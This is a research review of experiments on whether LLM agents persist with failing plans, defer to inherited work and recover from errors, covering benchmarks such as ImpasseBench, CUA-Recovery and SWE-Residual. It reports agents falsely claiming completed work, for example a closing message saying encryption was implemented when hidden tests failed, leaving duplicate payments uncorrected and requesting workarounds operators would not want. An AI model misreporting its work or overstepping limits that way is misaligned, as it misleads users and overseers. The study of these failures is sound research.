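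To help explain such a result, the researchers could vary whether the import times that contradict the diagnosis are in the context, one database query away, or impossible to recover. An agent that rejects the diagnosis only when the times are in the context can use evidence but does not look for it. The researchers could also test whether authorship matters by attributing the same diagnosis to the agent or to a colleague, with its wording and position unchanged. To distinguish a failure to check from a drive to finish, they would need a version of the task in which the agent earns credit for stopping to question the diagnosis.

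## Experiments on whether agents abandon a path that has failed

Planted errors show how a false statement affects later steps, but not whether agents give up a course of action once they can see it failing. People often persist, and psychologists have two terms for this. The sunk cost effect is continuing with something because of what it has already cost, although only future costs and benefits should matter. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing course because of earlier decisions in its favour. Barry Staw, who first described it in 1976, found it strongest in people who had made the original decision themselves and then seen it go badly.

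Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, give the example of two friends who have tickets to a distant basketball game on the day of a severe snowstorm. The more they paid for the tickets, the more likely they are to make the dangerous drive, although the money is gone whether or not they go.

Both terms refer to a reason for continuing, while over-persistence refers only to the behaviour. An agent that keeps rewriting joins may be treating its diagnosis as correct and giving no weight to the effort it has spent. To show a sunk cost effect, an experimenter has to vary the past investment and keep the prospects the same.

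### Investment decisions

Barkett and colleagues repeated Staw's experiment with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The model played an executive who put $10 million into one of a company's two divisions. Five years later in the scenario, it saw how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. In half of the 2,000 trials, a predecessor had made the first investment instead.

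After bad results, o4-mini gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave about $14 million in either case. Its allocations depended mostly on the results, and being responsible for the original choice made it slightly less willing to continue, whereas Staw's human subjects had become more willing. In 500 trials where o4-mini acted as an adviser instead, it never supported a vice-president's plan to reinvest in a division that had declined.

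Two further versions gave very different results. In one, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. Barkett and colleagues classed 99.2% of the decisions as escalation when the copies were equals, and 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. These figures are doubtful because the paper's averages are inconsistent. It gives the average share of money that went to one division as 0.992 for the first group and 0.462 for the second, but 0.487 for both together. The groups were nearly equal in size, so their joint average should be about 0.73.

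In the other version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and held stock options tied to the division. Across 2,000 trials, the model gave this division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The experiment had no comparison group without the personal history, so the result cannot show which detail mattered, or whether past commitment mattered at all. The stock options also gave the character a personal financial reason to support the division.

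Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, isolated the past investment more cleanly. The model, gpt-oss-120B, read short business scenarios and chose whether to continue a project. Some versions included a sentence about money already spent and others left it out, so the difference in how often the model continued measures the sunk cost effect. Bose also varied three other things:

- whether the prompt named the psychological effect under study or presented the task as routine
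- whether the scenario was a textbook one or an invented one that the model was unlikely to have seen in training
- whether the prompt described the model as agreeable, as sceptical or not at all

This gave twelve combinations, with 160 responses in each. The effect was exactly zero in nine of them and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three, compared with about 35 points in people. Bose also cites tests by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk cost effects in eight models.

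Bose's scenarios may have made the choice too easy. Bose told the model that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. If the model abandoned nearly every project for that reason, as the figures suggest, a sentence about past spending was unlikely to change its answer. A scenario with two almost equally good options would be a more sensitive test.

Another of Bose's experiments suggests that o4-mini may instead have been acting out an expected bias when it decided as the executive with the stock options. When gpt-oss-120B had to match the lengths of lines, it never went along with a group that gave the wrong answer unless the prompt said that this was the famous conformity experiment. It then conformed in 83.3% of trials on the textbook version. The model could evidently act out a human bias when the prompt indicated which one was expected. Barkett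 and colleagues' prompt may have given o4-mini a similar cue by asking the executive to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs. However, naming the sunk cost effect had no such result in Bose's test, so the name alone is probably not enough.

### A game in which switching has a price

In these scenarios, the model makes one or two decisions and someone else tells it how things are going. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a longer game that psychologists designed to study commitment to goals. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, one kind per net. On every turn, the player accepts an offer of one kind. Choosing the same kind again adds to the net, while choosing another empties it first. The offers change over time, sometimes suddenly, so it can be worth throwing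 away a half-full net.

Persistence is often sensible here because a half-full net brings the player closer to a point. The researchers therefore calculated how much a player would gain by switching at each turn, after accounting for the catch it would lose. A player's indifference point is the gain at which it is equally likely to switch or stay. A perfect player has an indifference point of 0, and a player that stays too long has a positive one.

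People averaged 3.17. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.49) and Qwen3 32B (2.67) did not differ significantly from people, while GPT-5 stayed longer, at 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched once in each of 10 runs and never in the other 30, so the researchers could not calculate a value for it. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily (−1.68). This hurt performance far more than GPT-5's persistence did, as Centaur filled an average of 20 nets, compared with 37 for GPT-5 and 39 for people.

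Some models stay too long in the game, but the game doesn't show why. A model that gave no weight to past effort would still stay too long if it planned badly or misjudged the new offers.

Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment shows that models can persist when they have nothing to lose by switching. On each turn, players chose one of six potions and tried to discover its recipe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although the ingredients it tried worked on only 7% of turns. When the researchers described the potions as acrobatic moves but kept the same rules, Claude's success rate rose to 45%, so the result depends partly on the wording. GPT-5.4, which played through a web page as people had, tended to repeat both the potion and the ingredients whether or not they had worked. The recipes never changed, so a failed combination could not work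 if repeated.

### Search agents with a dead end behind them

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* uses a task closer to ordinary agent work. The researchers built small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead from the event to the curator and on to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain of documents starts with the event's organising committee and leads to an organisation unrelated to the answer.

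Before the agent began, the researchers filled its context with up to ten searches along the wrong chain, presented as its own earlier tool calls with their real results. They then told it to continue from where it left off and gave it twelve more calls. They counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

A long history might reduce switching simply because it is long. The researchers therefore also tested a neutral history of ten searches for unrelated documents in the same collection, with the same structure and nearly the same length. If *p*₀, *p*ₙ and *p*_d are the switching rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, the total drop has two parts:

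*p*₀ − *p*_d = (*p*₀ − *p*ₙ) + (*p*ₙ − *p*_d).

The first part is the effect of any history of that length, and the second is the effect of the dead end itself.

With no history, all nine models switched every time. With a neutral history, only Qwen3-Next switched less often, in 87% of runs. After a dead end, its rate fell to 23.5%, so 13 points of its total drop came from having a history and 63.5 from the dead end. Seven other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, switched between 3.6 and 17.4 points less often after a dead end than after a neutral history, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop. All eight still left the dead end in more than 80% of runs.

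Failed work in the context can therefore make an agent less likely to change direction, and the length of the context does not explain this. The result does not establish a sunk cost effect, however. The dead-end searches, unlike the neutral ones, had turned up names that looked relevant to the question, and the agent may have followed those names as promising leads. The instruction to continue from where it had left off may also have encouraged it to stay on the same path. If effort already spent were the reason, switching should fall steadily as the number of failed searches grows, but Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already dropped a long way after two.

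To test the effect of authorship separately, the researchers summarised the same dead-end searches in one line each and placed the summary before the question. One version of the prompt described the searches as the agent's own work so far, and the other described them as notes from a previous assistant. If agents defer to their own work, they should switch more often when the searches are attributed to another assistant.

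None of the ten models showed a detectable difference between how often they switched after their own work and after another assistant's. For eight of them, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. Qwen3-Next had the largest difference, switching 8 points less often after another assistant's work. This is the opposite of a bias toward its own work, but it was not statistically significant.

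This is fairly strong evidence that a label saying who did the work matters little. *Self-Attribution Bias* also found that a label had little effect, but it found a larger effect when the work appeared as the model's own earlier turn. The search experiment did not test whether it matters who did the work in that format. In both of its versions, the agent read a summary of the work in the user's message. The summaries listed searches and results but no reasoning, so the agent had no earlier argument of its own to defend.

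In an exploratory version, the agents did the failed work themselves. The search tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end and then worked normally. In many runs, including 87.5% of Qwen3-Next's, the agent answered before making a sixth search. Among the runs that continued, the share that switched ranged from 49% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% for MiniMax M2.5. The researchers ran no neutral version of this test, so it does not show how much the agents' own failed searches held them back.

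### A past cost and a context full of reasoning

The results disagree less than they seem to. The investment studies mostly tested whether a model gives weight to a past cost or decision described to it. A sentence such as "the company has already spent $10 million" is no reason to expect success, and the scenario usually includes a clear reason to stop. The model also chooses between two options, so it cannot continue merely because it never considered stopping.

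An agent rarely faces the choice in that form during a long run. It has to notice by itself that its approach is failing and think of an alternative. Besides a record of effort, its context holds plans, interpretations of results and explanations for earlier setbacks, all of which are arguments for continuing. Because of these, the agent in the sales report task might rewrite another join even if its earlier work had taken no effort.

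Models can therefore pass a sunk cost test and still persist too long in a run. The prefilled searches fall somewhere between the two, since they give the agent a realistic series of results without the reasoning that would normally accompany it. Having an agent continue another agent's real failed run would be more realistic, because the history would include that reasoning.

### Twelve ways to block a repair

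To say that an agent continued for too long, researchers need to know when it should have stopped. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built the ImpasseBench benchmark around this requirement in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 solvable software repairs from ten Python projects and left the bugs unchanged, but added faults to the agent's working environment that obstructed the repairs.

| Type of fault | The twelve blockers | What the agent should do |
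|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | Read-only file system; no space to write; source code it cannot read; source code it cannot change; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Check for a permitted way round, then report what outside help it needs |
| Limit on testing | Tests it cannot read; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Keep useful changes and say what it could not test |
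| Temporary fault | One failed call to git; two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again and continue |
| Mismatch | The reported bug is already gone | Check, then report that there is nothing to fix |

The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. A simple policy cannot score well because the faults are mixed. An agent that asks for help at the first error fails on the temporary faults, while one that never stops fails on the persistent barriers.

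For each blocker, Chen and colleagues wrote a card, hidden from the agent, that states what evidence is enough to identify the problem. A program compares the card with each tool call and its output. For the persistent barriers and limits on testing, the rule amounts to

*E*(*t*) = *F*(*t*) × *D*(*t*) × *R*(*t*),

where each term is 0 until its condition is met and 1 from then on. *F* requires enough failures of the expected kind, *D* requires an observation that reveals the cause, and *R* requires a failed attempt at recovery. Only the missing package needs the last of these, so *R* is 1 from the start for the other blockers. The evidence is sufficient at the first step where *E* equals 1.

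If the agent cannot change the source code, for example, it must have an edit refused and also either see that another account owns the files or try to change the permissions and fail. If the sandbox is lost, three calls in a row must fail, because the temporary fault produces the same error twice before it clears.

This scoring rule does not prove that nothing else could work. An agent might reasonably try a few more things after that step, so a short delay is weak evidence that it is persisting with a failed plan. The rule also shows only that the evidence appeared in the agent's context, and the agent may not have understood it.

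### What agents did once they had the evidence

Eight models attempted the tasks, with a budget of 80 steps per run. In every run, the agent could run commands, edit files or end the run by calling "task_complete", which let it stop honestly by stating that it had not verified its work and explaining why. The full data set has 19,371 runs, and in about half of them the agent also had a tool for requesting help.

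Under the persistent barriers, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs without the extra tool, on average within the first eight steps. Yet in 33.5% they went on to exhaust the budget. Once they had enough evidence, they made about 39 more tool calls on average, and only a fifth of runs ended within ten steps. The budget was generous, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it. In 3.8% of the blocked runs, agents also requested workarounds that their operators would not have wanted, always after they had enough evidence.

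The average conceals very large differences between models. The last two columns show what happened when agents also had the tool for requesting help.

| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence | Exhausted budget | Exhausted budget, with tool | Requested help, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
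| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |

Skill at fixing bugs does not explain these differences. When nothing blocked them, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 68% of the bugs and Qwen3-Coder 30B fixed 43%, yet Gemini was the one that often ran until it used up its budget.

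Agents also persisted in different ways. When the sandbox disappeared early, 79% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which made slightly more calls. A detector that checks only for repeated commands would catch Kimi but miss Haiku. The call totals also overstate how much of the later work was pointless. In one run with a missing package, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 3 that its path had failed, but it made 77 more calls, including attempts to write a replacement for the package.

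When the reported bug was already gone, agents correctly said so and left the code alone in only 10.7% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro exhausted its budget in 55% of its runs in this situation, more often than when something blocked the repair.

### A tool for asking for help

The extra tool, called "escalate_to_human", ends the run and files a ticket that describes the problem and the help needed. The prompt told agents to use it for lasting faults in the environment that they could not fix themselves. Chen and colleagues ran each model on the same task and fault with and without the tool.

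Among pairs in which both runs gathered sufficient evidence, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of later calls fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The agents took about 7.5 steps to gather sufficient evidence with or without the tool. The tool seems to have changed how they responded to a problem without helping them find it sooner. But it always came with the instruction to use it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a new action from the effect of permission to stop.

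The two Qwen models often did not use the tool. They already did better than the worst models, because they normally ended the run themselves and labeled their work unverified. But they stopped without requesting the help that would have let them finish.

The tool also caused some agents to give up too soon. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, ten of 816 runs ended with the agent asking for help without having made any repair. Nine of these were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, although this drop was not statistically significant. Across all models, the tool made little difference to success on tasks with no fault or a temporary one. On the missing bugs, the share of correct responses rose only from 10.7% to 11.5%.

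GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 74% of the help tickets sufficient for someone to take over. Nearly all of them identified the blocker and the help needed, but 36% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had already done or tested. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgment.

### A monitor for a model that does not ask

For Qwen3-Coder 30B, which used the tool least, Chen and colleagues added a rule-based monitor to the scaffold. It checks the tool output for patterns such as a refused edit, a different owner and a refused permission change on the same file. When it finds one, it adds a message that lists these observations and prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible, and it offers a partly completed ticket. The agent can ignore the message and carry on.

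They tested the monitor on 102 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified with five persistent barriers. If the agent requested help, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with its remaining steps. The monitor raised the share of runs in which the agent requested help from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share that ended in a successful repair from 7.6% to 21.8%. Most of the gain came from source code that the agent could not change or could not read. The agent did no better when the sandbox was lost, because the monitor's rules could not distinguish a lasting failure from a temporary one and it sent no message.

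Chen and colleagues had also set a standard in advance for showing that the monitor did no harm on ordinary tasks, and the results did not meet it. The success rate was 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it, and the data could not rule out a much larger loss. However, the monitor sent no messages during those tasks, so the small difference is probably due to chance.

The monitor's success is little evidence of how well it would work in the worst cases of over-persistence. Qwen3-Coder 30B almost never exhausted its budget even without the monitor, and the researchers did not test the monitor on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Kimi K2.5.

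### Does training to finish explain it?

Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards completed tasks. Their results partly fit this explanation. The agents carried on despite the evidence in front of them, and most stopped much sooner once the prompt made stopping acceptable. The barriers came from the environment, so the agents did not start with a false diagnosis of their own to defend. Trust in their own earlier work is therefore a less natural explanation here than for the invented sales report task.

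But ImpasseBench did not vary training. Developers generally train coding agents to finish tasks, yet the share of blocked runs that exhausted the budget ranged from 0% to 90% across these models. If training is the cause, some detail of it must matter a great deal, and the experiment does not show which. The agents also readily dropped the habit when given an extra tool and an instruction. Alternatively, the agents may have been following their instructions. The user had asked for a repair, and without the extra tool the only way to stop was to call "task_complete". An agent might avoid calling it while the bug remained, whether or not training had given it a strong tendency to finish tasks.

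The monitor provides some evidence that agents fail to check what is already in their context. Its message repeated facts that Qwen3-Coder 30B had already seen, yet the model's requests for help more than doubled. Perhaps the model had not put those facts together. But the message also included an invitation to reconsider and most of a ticket, either of which could have caused the increase.

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, giving some copies credit for a justified stop and others credit only for a finished repair. The closest experiment so far is by Dang and colleagues, who changed only the length of the training examples and did not reward stopping.

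ImpasseBench also leaves out failures that begin with the agent's own mistake. A simple rule can recognise the error message from a refused edit, but in the sales report task every edit succeeds and the only warning is a test total that is still too high. A monitor that looks for permission errors would find nothing, and an agent convinced that two faulty joins remain has no reason to ask for help.

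## Experiments that restart agents from failed or unfinished work

In ImpasseBench, the researchers created the obstacle themselves, so they knew when a repair had become hopeless. When a failure begins with the agent's own mistake, researchers don't know in advance which step ruined the run. They can find out by restoring the run to a given step, letting the agent continue from there many times, and counting how often it succeeds.

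### The chance of success partway through a run

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* uses the term prefix value for the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from a given point with the budget it has left. If *h*ₜ is the history after *t* steps and *B* is the total budget in steps, then

*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr(success | *h*ₜ, with *B* − *t* steps left).

*V* starts at the agent's ordinary success rate on the task and ends at 0 if the run fails. The drops along the way, minus any recoveries, add up to the starting value, so researchers can work out how much each step lowered the chance of success.

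The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking off and a budget of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. It solved 77 every time and never solved 28. The researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it solved between two and six times, where a failure was neither certain nor a fluke. They then repeated each run's commands in a fresh copy of the environment and compared the results with the record. They discarded runs with any important difference, which left 47.

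To estimate *V* at a step, they gave the agent the recorded history up to that step, with nothing added, and let it continue with new random choices. They ran eight continuations from each regularly spaced step and up to 32 on either side of the largest drops in *V*. They ran an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

The researchers also use the same data to find a point of no return, the earliest step after which they can be 95% confident that the chance of success stays below 15%. They base it on many continuations, unlike lock-in in the annotated coding runs, which is based on a single run.

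### A harmless search

In one of the 47 runs, the agent had to fix the spacing between subfigures in matplotlib. At step 5, it was reading the code for the SubFigure class, and 9 of 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it wrote that a different class, GridSpec, must handle the spacing, and ran a file search. None of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded.

The search changed no files and used only one step of the budget, so the drop must come almost entirely from the agent's thought and the search results, which the step added to the context. This is unusually direct evidence that an agent's own interpretation can ruin a run before the agent has edited anything. Deleting the thought and keeping the search results would show which of the two caused the drop. The experiment also does not show whether the same thought would have done as much harm if someone else had written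 it.

In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit. The agent was usually reading at that step, but reading also made up three quarters of all steps. Many failures had no clear turning point, since in 30 runs no single drop accounted for half of the total loss.

The researchers also had four OpenAI models read the failed runs and mark the first mistake in each. For 66% of these labels, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step, and only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. In the matplotlib run, three of the judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth chose step 49, where a test passed. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance of success still did not drop at five of the ten steps the researchers measured.

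Some of this disagreement may be noise. The researchers ran as few as 16 continuations on each side of a marked step, which is too few to detect a small drop. In simulations, even their full procedure found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about hindsight labels in general, because a mistake may do its damage at a different step from the one where it becomes easy to see.

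### When a restart is worth it

An agent should start again when a fresh run is more likely to succeed than the current one. If *R*(*b*) is the chance that a fresh run succeeds within *b* steps, the researchers' rule is to restart at the first step where

*R*(*B* − *t*) − *V*(*h*ₜ) ≥ 0.10.

Suppose an agent has used 30 of its 100 steps. A fresh run would have a 50% chance of succeeding within the remaining 70 steps, but the current run has only a 20% chance, so the agent should restart. With ten steps left, a fresh run would almost certainly run out of steps, and the agent might as well continue.

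The researchers calculated that this rule would raise the average success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, assuming it never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. They also tested actual restarts in 240 fresh runs with the reduced budget. The agent succeeded in 39% of these runs, compared with 26% when it continued, but the researchers had predicted 45% for restarting.

Whether restarting helps depends on when it happens. By the same kind of calculation, restarting at the step a judge had marked would lower the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, and always restarting at step 10 would lower it by 7. Using the rule in practice would require a way to estimate *V* with little compute, since running hundreds of continuations takes far more compute than the run they might save. The rule also gained only 5 points with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, which seldom solved a task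 in a few steps.

Restarts had a good chance of helping because the agent solved each of these tasks in some attempts. They may not help if the model makes the same mistake each time. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle in which the player moves screws between holes to free boards. If the empty holes fill up before another board comes loose, the level is unsolvable, but the game doesn't indicate this.

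GPT-5.6 Sol started from 24 of these dead ends and recovered in only eight. In two thirds of the runs, it blamed the rejected moves on missed clicks. When told in the prompt that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 retries on a restarted board, in which they erased the failed attempt from the agent's context, kept it in full, or replaced it with the agent's own summary. No retry solved the level, and 79% ended in the same dead end as before. Agents that could read their full history returned to that dead end at least as often as those that could not. In all 24 summaries, the agent blamed poor execution or missing observations and never mentioned that the holes had run out.

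The agent rebuilt the dead end after its history had been erased, so deference to earlier work cannot explain why it did so. The model seems biased toward moves that make visible progress, whatever its context contains. In an ordinary run, this bias would look like an agent persisting with its first plan.

### Computer-use agents that inherit their own errors

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied recovery in agents that operate a desktop computer. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished.

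Hu and colleagues built their test by joining shorter tasks into workflows in which one task's result feeds into the next. They recorded the correct value at every stage so they could trace a failure back to the error that caused it. Human annotators checked each case, and experts repaired any unrelated mistakes that came earlier. This produced 2,250 erroneous states from 619 failed runs by six agents. Each agent took over its own failed runs between 0 and 25 steps after the error. It had up to 100 more steps and was not told that anything was wrong.

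The agents usually did not recognise a problem in the inherited work. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recognition rate, 44.0%, when it inherited the work five steps after the error. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of full completion in at least one of three tries, 25.5%, when it inherited the work twenty steps after the error. GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the original tasks from a clean start, but that comparison exaggerates the effect of an inherited error, because the original tasks are shorter and the test includes only workflows that the agent had already failed.

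Many of the errors were also hard to see. In 60% of the 602 failures where the error eventually became explicit, the evidence first appeared at the last step. To find such an error earlier, an agent would have had to recheck work that looked fine.

Noticing the error helped only a little. Agents completed the task in 15.6% of runs in which they recognised the problem and 12.2% of runs in which they did not. The effect of noticing may be smaller than this difference, because errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix. According to Hu and colleagues, agents often identified a problem but then left the affected data alone or repaired only part of the damage.

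Hu and colleagues also tested whether training could improve recovery. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from erroneous states with hints about what had gone wrong, and used a stronger model where Qwen failed. They kept only the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints and trained Qwen on the resulting 8,577 runs. On new failures, its average awareness rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. A control model trained on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows reached 23.6%.

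The control makes it likely that most of the gain came from the examples of recovery rather than from extra practice with the applications. This supports a version of the training explanation in which agents carry on because they have seen few examples of recovering from errors, whether or not anyone rewarded them for finishing. Full recovery was still rare. The rate of completing a task in at least one of three tries rose from 1.2% to 4.7% when agents restarted immediately after an error, and stayed at zero when they restarted twenty or more steps later. The test contains only faulty states, so it cannot show whether the trained model also became more likely to mistake correct work for faulty work. But the model improved on tasks from a clean start, which suggests that any such mistakes did not do much harm.

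### From knowing about an error to repairing it

If agents fail mainly because they do not check earlier work, telling them where to look should help. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested this with 129 errors that agents had made in customer service and other tasks that use software tools. In one, an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and got a message confirming success. Twelve models continued from the same errors, usually with another model's history in their context. They received either no help, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan.

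| Help given | All models: corrected the error | All models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1 Sol: corrected the error | GPT-6.1 Sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice of an error | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

For a complete recovery, the agent must also finish the task without damaging anything else and, if there is a user, tell them about the error. GPT-6.1 Sol attempted only two of the three sets of tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with the averages.

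Some of the errors had no possible fix. Dokme and colleagues had demonstrated a fix in advance for 57 of the others, but even with a plan, the best model completed only 54% of the recoveries it attempted on those 57. Most models therefore needed more than a prompt to review their earlier work. The faulty step was in their history and had been identified, but they still did not work out what to do about it. In the puzzle experiment, a single sentence was enough to prompt a restart, probably because the remedy was pressing one button, which takes less work than repairing a corrupted record.

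Success on the task can also hide an uncorrected error. In one set of tasks, agents achieved the requested result in 84 runs but left the original error in place in 40 of them. Some of these errors were duplicate payments.

*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower skill, returning to an earlier state after going off course. The researchers interrupted successful desktop runs and deliberately pushed the agent off track. An agent counted as recovered if it got back to a screen that matched the earlier one and the rest of the original actions then completed the task.

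Agents seldom restored an earlier state without being told to. EvoCUA-32B, a model trained for computer use, did so in fewer than 1% of cases. When Bang and colleagues told agents to restore the earlier state and showed them what it looked like, the average success rate was about 18 percentage points higher. General models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, and models specially trained for computer use improved the least. Bang and colleagues suspect that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back, which is consistent with the training results of Hu and colleagues.

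This test would count an agent as failing if it repaired the damage without returning to the earlier screen, so the low unprompted rate does not show that the agents ignored their errors.

Going back partway can be better than starting over because it keeps the good work. In a separate experiment, EvoCUA-32B solved more of the tasks it had failed when it resumed from the middle of a run than when it restarted from the beginning, at least with only a few tries. But the researchers restored the mid-run states for it. When agents had to restore the states themselves, the benefit was small. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.3% with the best method, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, a change small enough to be chance. After an imperfect restoration, agents sometimes acted as though a closed menu were still open.

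### Work that another agent declared finished

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, collected 198 attempts at programming and command-line tasks in which an agent had declared the work complete although it failed the hidden tests. They then gave a new agent the original request and the files or machine as the first agent had left them, but not the first agent's history or any sign that the work had failed.

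Most of the inherited work was nearly right. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the typical inherited attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. Yet all five agents did much worse when they started from these attempts than when they started from the untouched project.

| Agent | Success from a clean start | Success with inherited work | Failed runs ending with the same tests failing |
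|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

From a clean start, the agents passed between 73% and 88% of the tests that the inherited work failed, compared with between 14% and 48% when they started from that work. The drops range from 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points. Task difficulty does not explain them, because each agent attempted the same tasks from both starting points.

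Li and colleagues call this pattern acceptance bias. The agent treats the existing work as a guide to what remains to be done and doesn't compare it with the request. Every agent looked at the inherited changes, but none threw them away and started again. Some files needed changes that the first agent never made. The new agents edited these files in more than 40% of runs from a clean start but in at most 15% of runs with inherited work, even though they often opened the files.

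In one task, the agent had to add encryption to a project called one-dump. Gemini-3.8-Flash read the inherited code, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted without changing a file. It wrote in its closing message, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." Eleven hidden tests still failed, though the same model had passed all eleven from a clean start.

GPT-6 Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, while three of the other agents did so in at most two runs. GPT-6 Sol still lost 32 points, so noticing the defect did not guarantee a repair here either.

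Some deference to existing files is reasonable, because as far as the agents knew, the user could have made the unexplained changes they found in the project. But the request listed what the finished program had to do, so an agent could have checked the program against that list without knowing who wrote the code.

These agents accepted work they had not done, with none of their own earlier reasoning in the context, so authorship cannot fully explain why agents trust existing work. Gemini's closing message is consistent with a weaker version of that explanation, in which an agent treats whatever it finds in its workspace as its own. The result also doesn't show that agents would treat their own work the same way. They might trust it even more, since it comes with the arguments that produced it.

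### Does more history help?

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a test in which five models that are now old, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, took over command-line tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed. Their average success rate was 11.2%, compared with 26.3% on the standard version of the benchmark, although the failed tasks were probably harder than average. The models did best when they received only the machine as GPT-4o-mini had left it, worse when they also received a summary of its actions, and worst with the full list of actions.

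KC and Budathoki (2026) found the opposite in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points during software repairs and had three models, including Qwen3.6-27B itself, continue from the same files. Giving the models the full record of the earlier work along with the files raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points compared with giving them the files alone. It also more than halved the typical number of actions and tool results in a run.

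In one experiment, the inherited work came from GPT-4o-mini runs that had all failed. KC and Budathoki instead interrupted work in progress, and the bug was already fixed in 61 of their 181 cases. They also told the new agent to treat the record as historical evidence and to inspect the project before relying on it. That instruction may have prevented some of the deference to earlier work seen elsewhere, but they did not test the record without it.

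*The Handoff Tax* (2026) supports the idea that the quality of the history matters. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one with the full history, it recovered 47% of the quality gap between them for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. The stronger model did better without the weaker model's history. When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, keeping the history helped.

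History therefore seems to help when it contains sound work and hurt when it contains a bad diagnosis. An agent in the middle of a failing run has a history with a bad diagnosis in it, and usually cannot tell. The retries in *LongPuzzleBench* are a partial exception, since the failed history made them neither better nor worse. But there were no successes under any condition, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

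### What a matched test of authorship would need

None of these experiments compares how an agent treats its own failed work with how it treats someone else's equally bad work. Hu and colleagues mostly gave agents their own failures, and Li and colleagues gave them other agents' failures, but the two studies also used different tasks and gave different information about earlier steps. The search experiment varied whether the earlier work was attributed to the agent or to someone else and found no detectable difference, but the history it used contained no reasoning.

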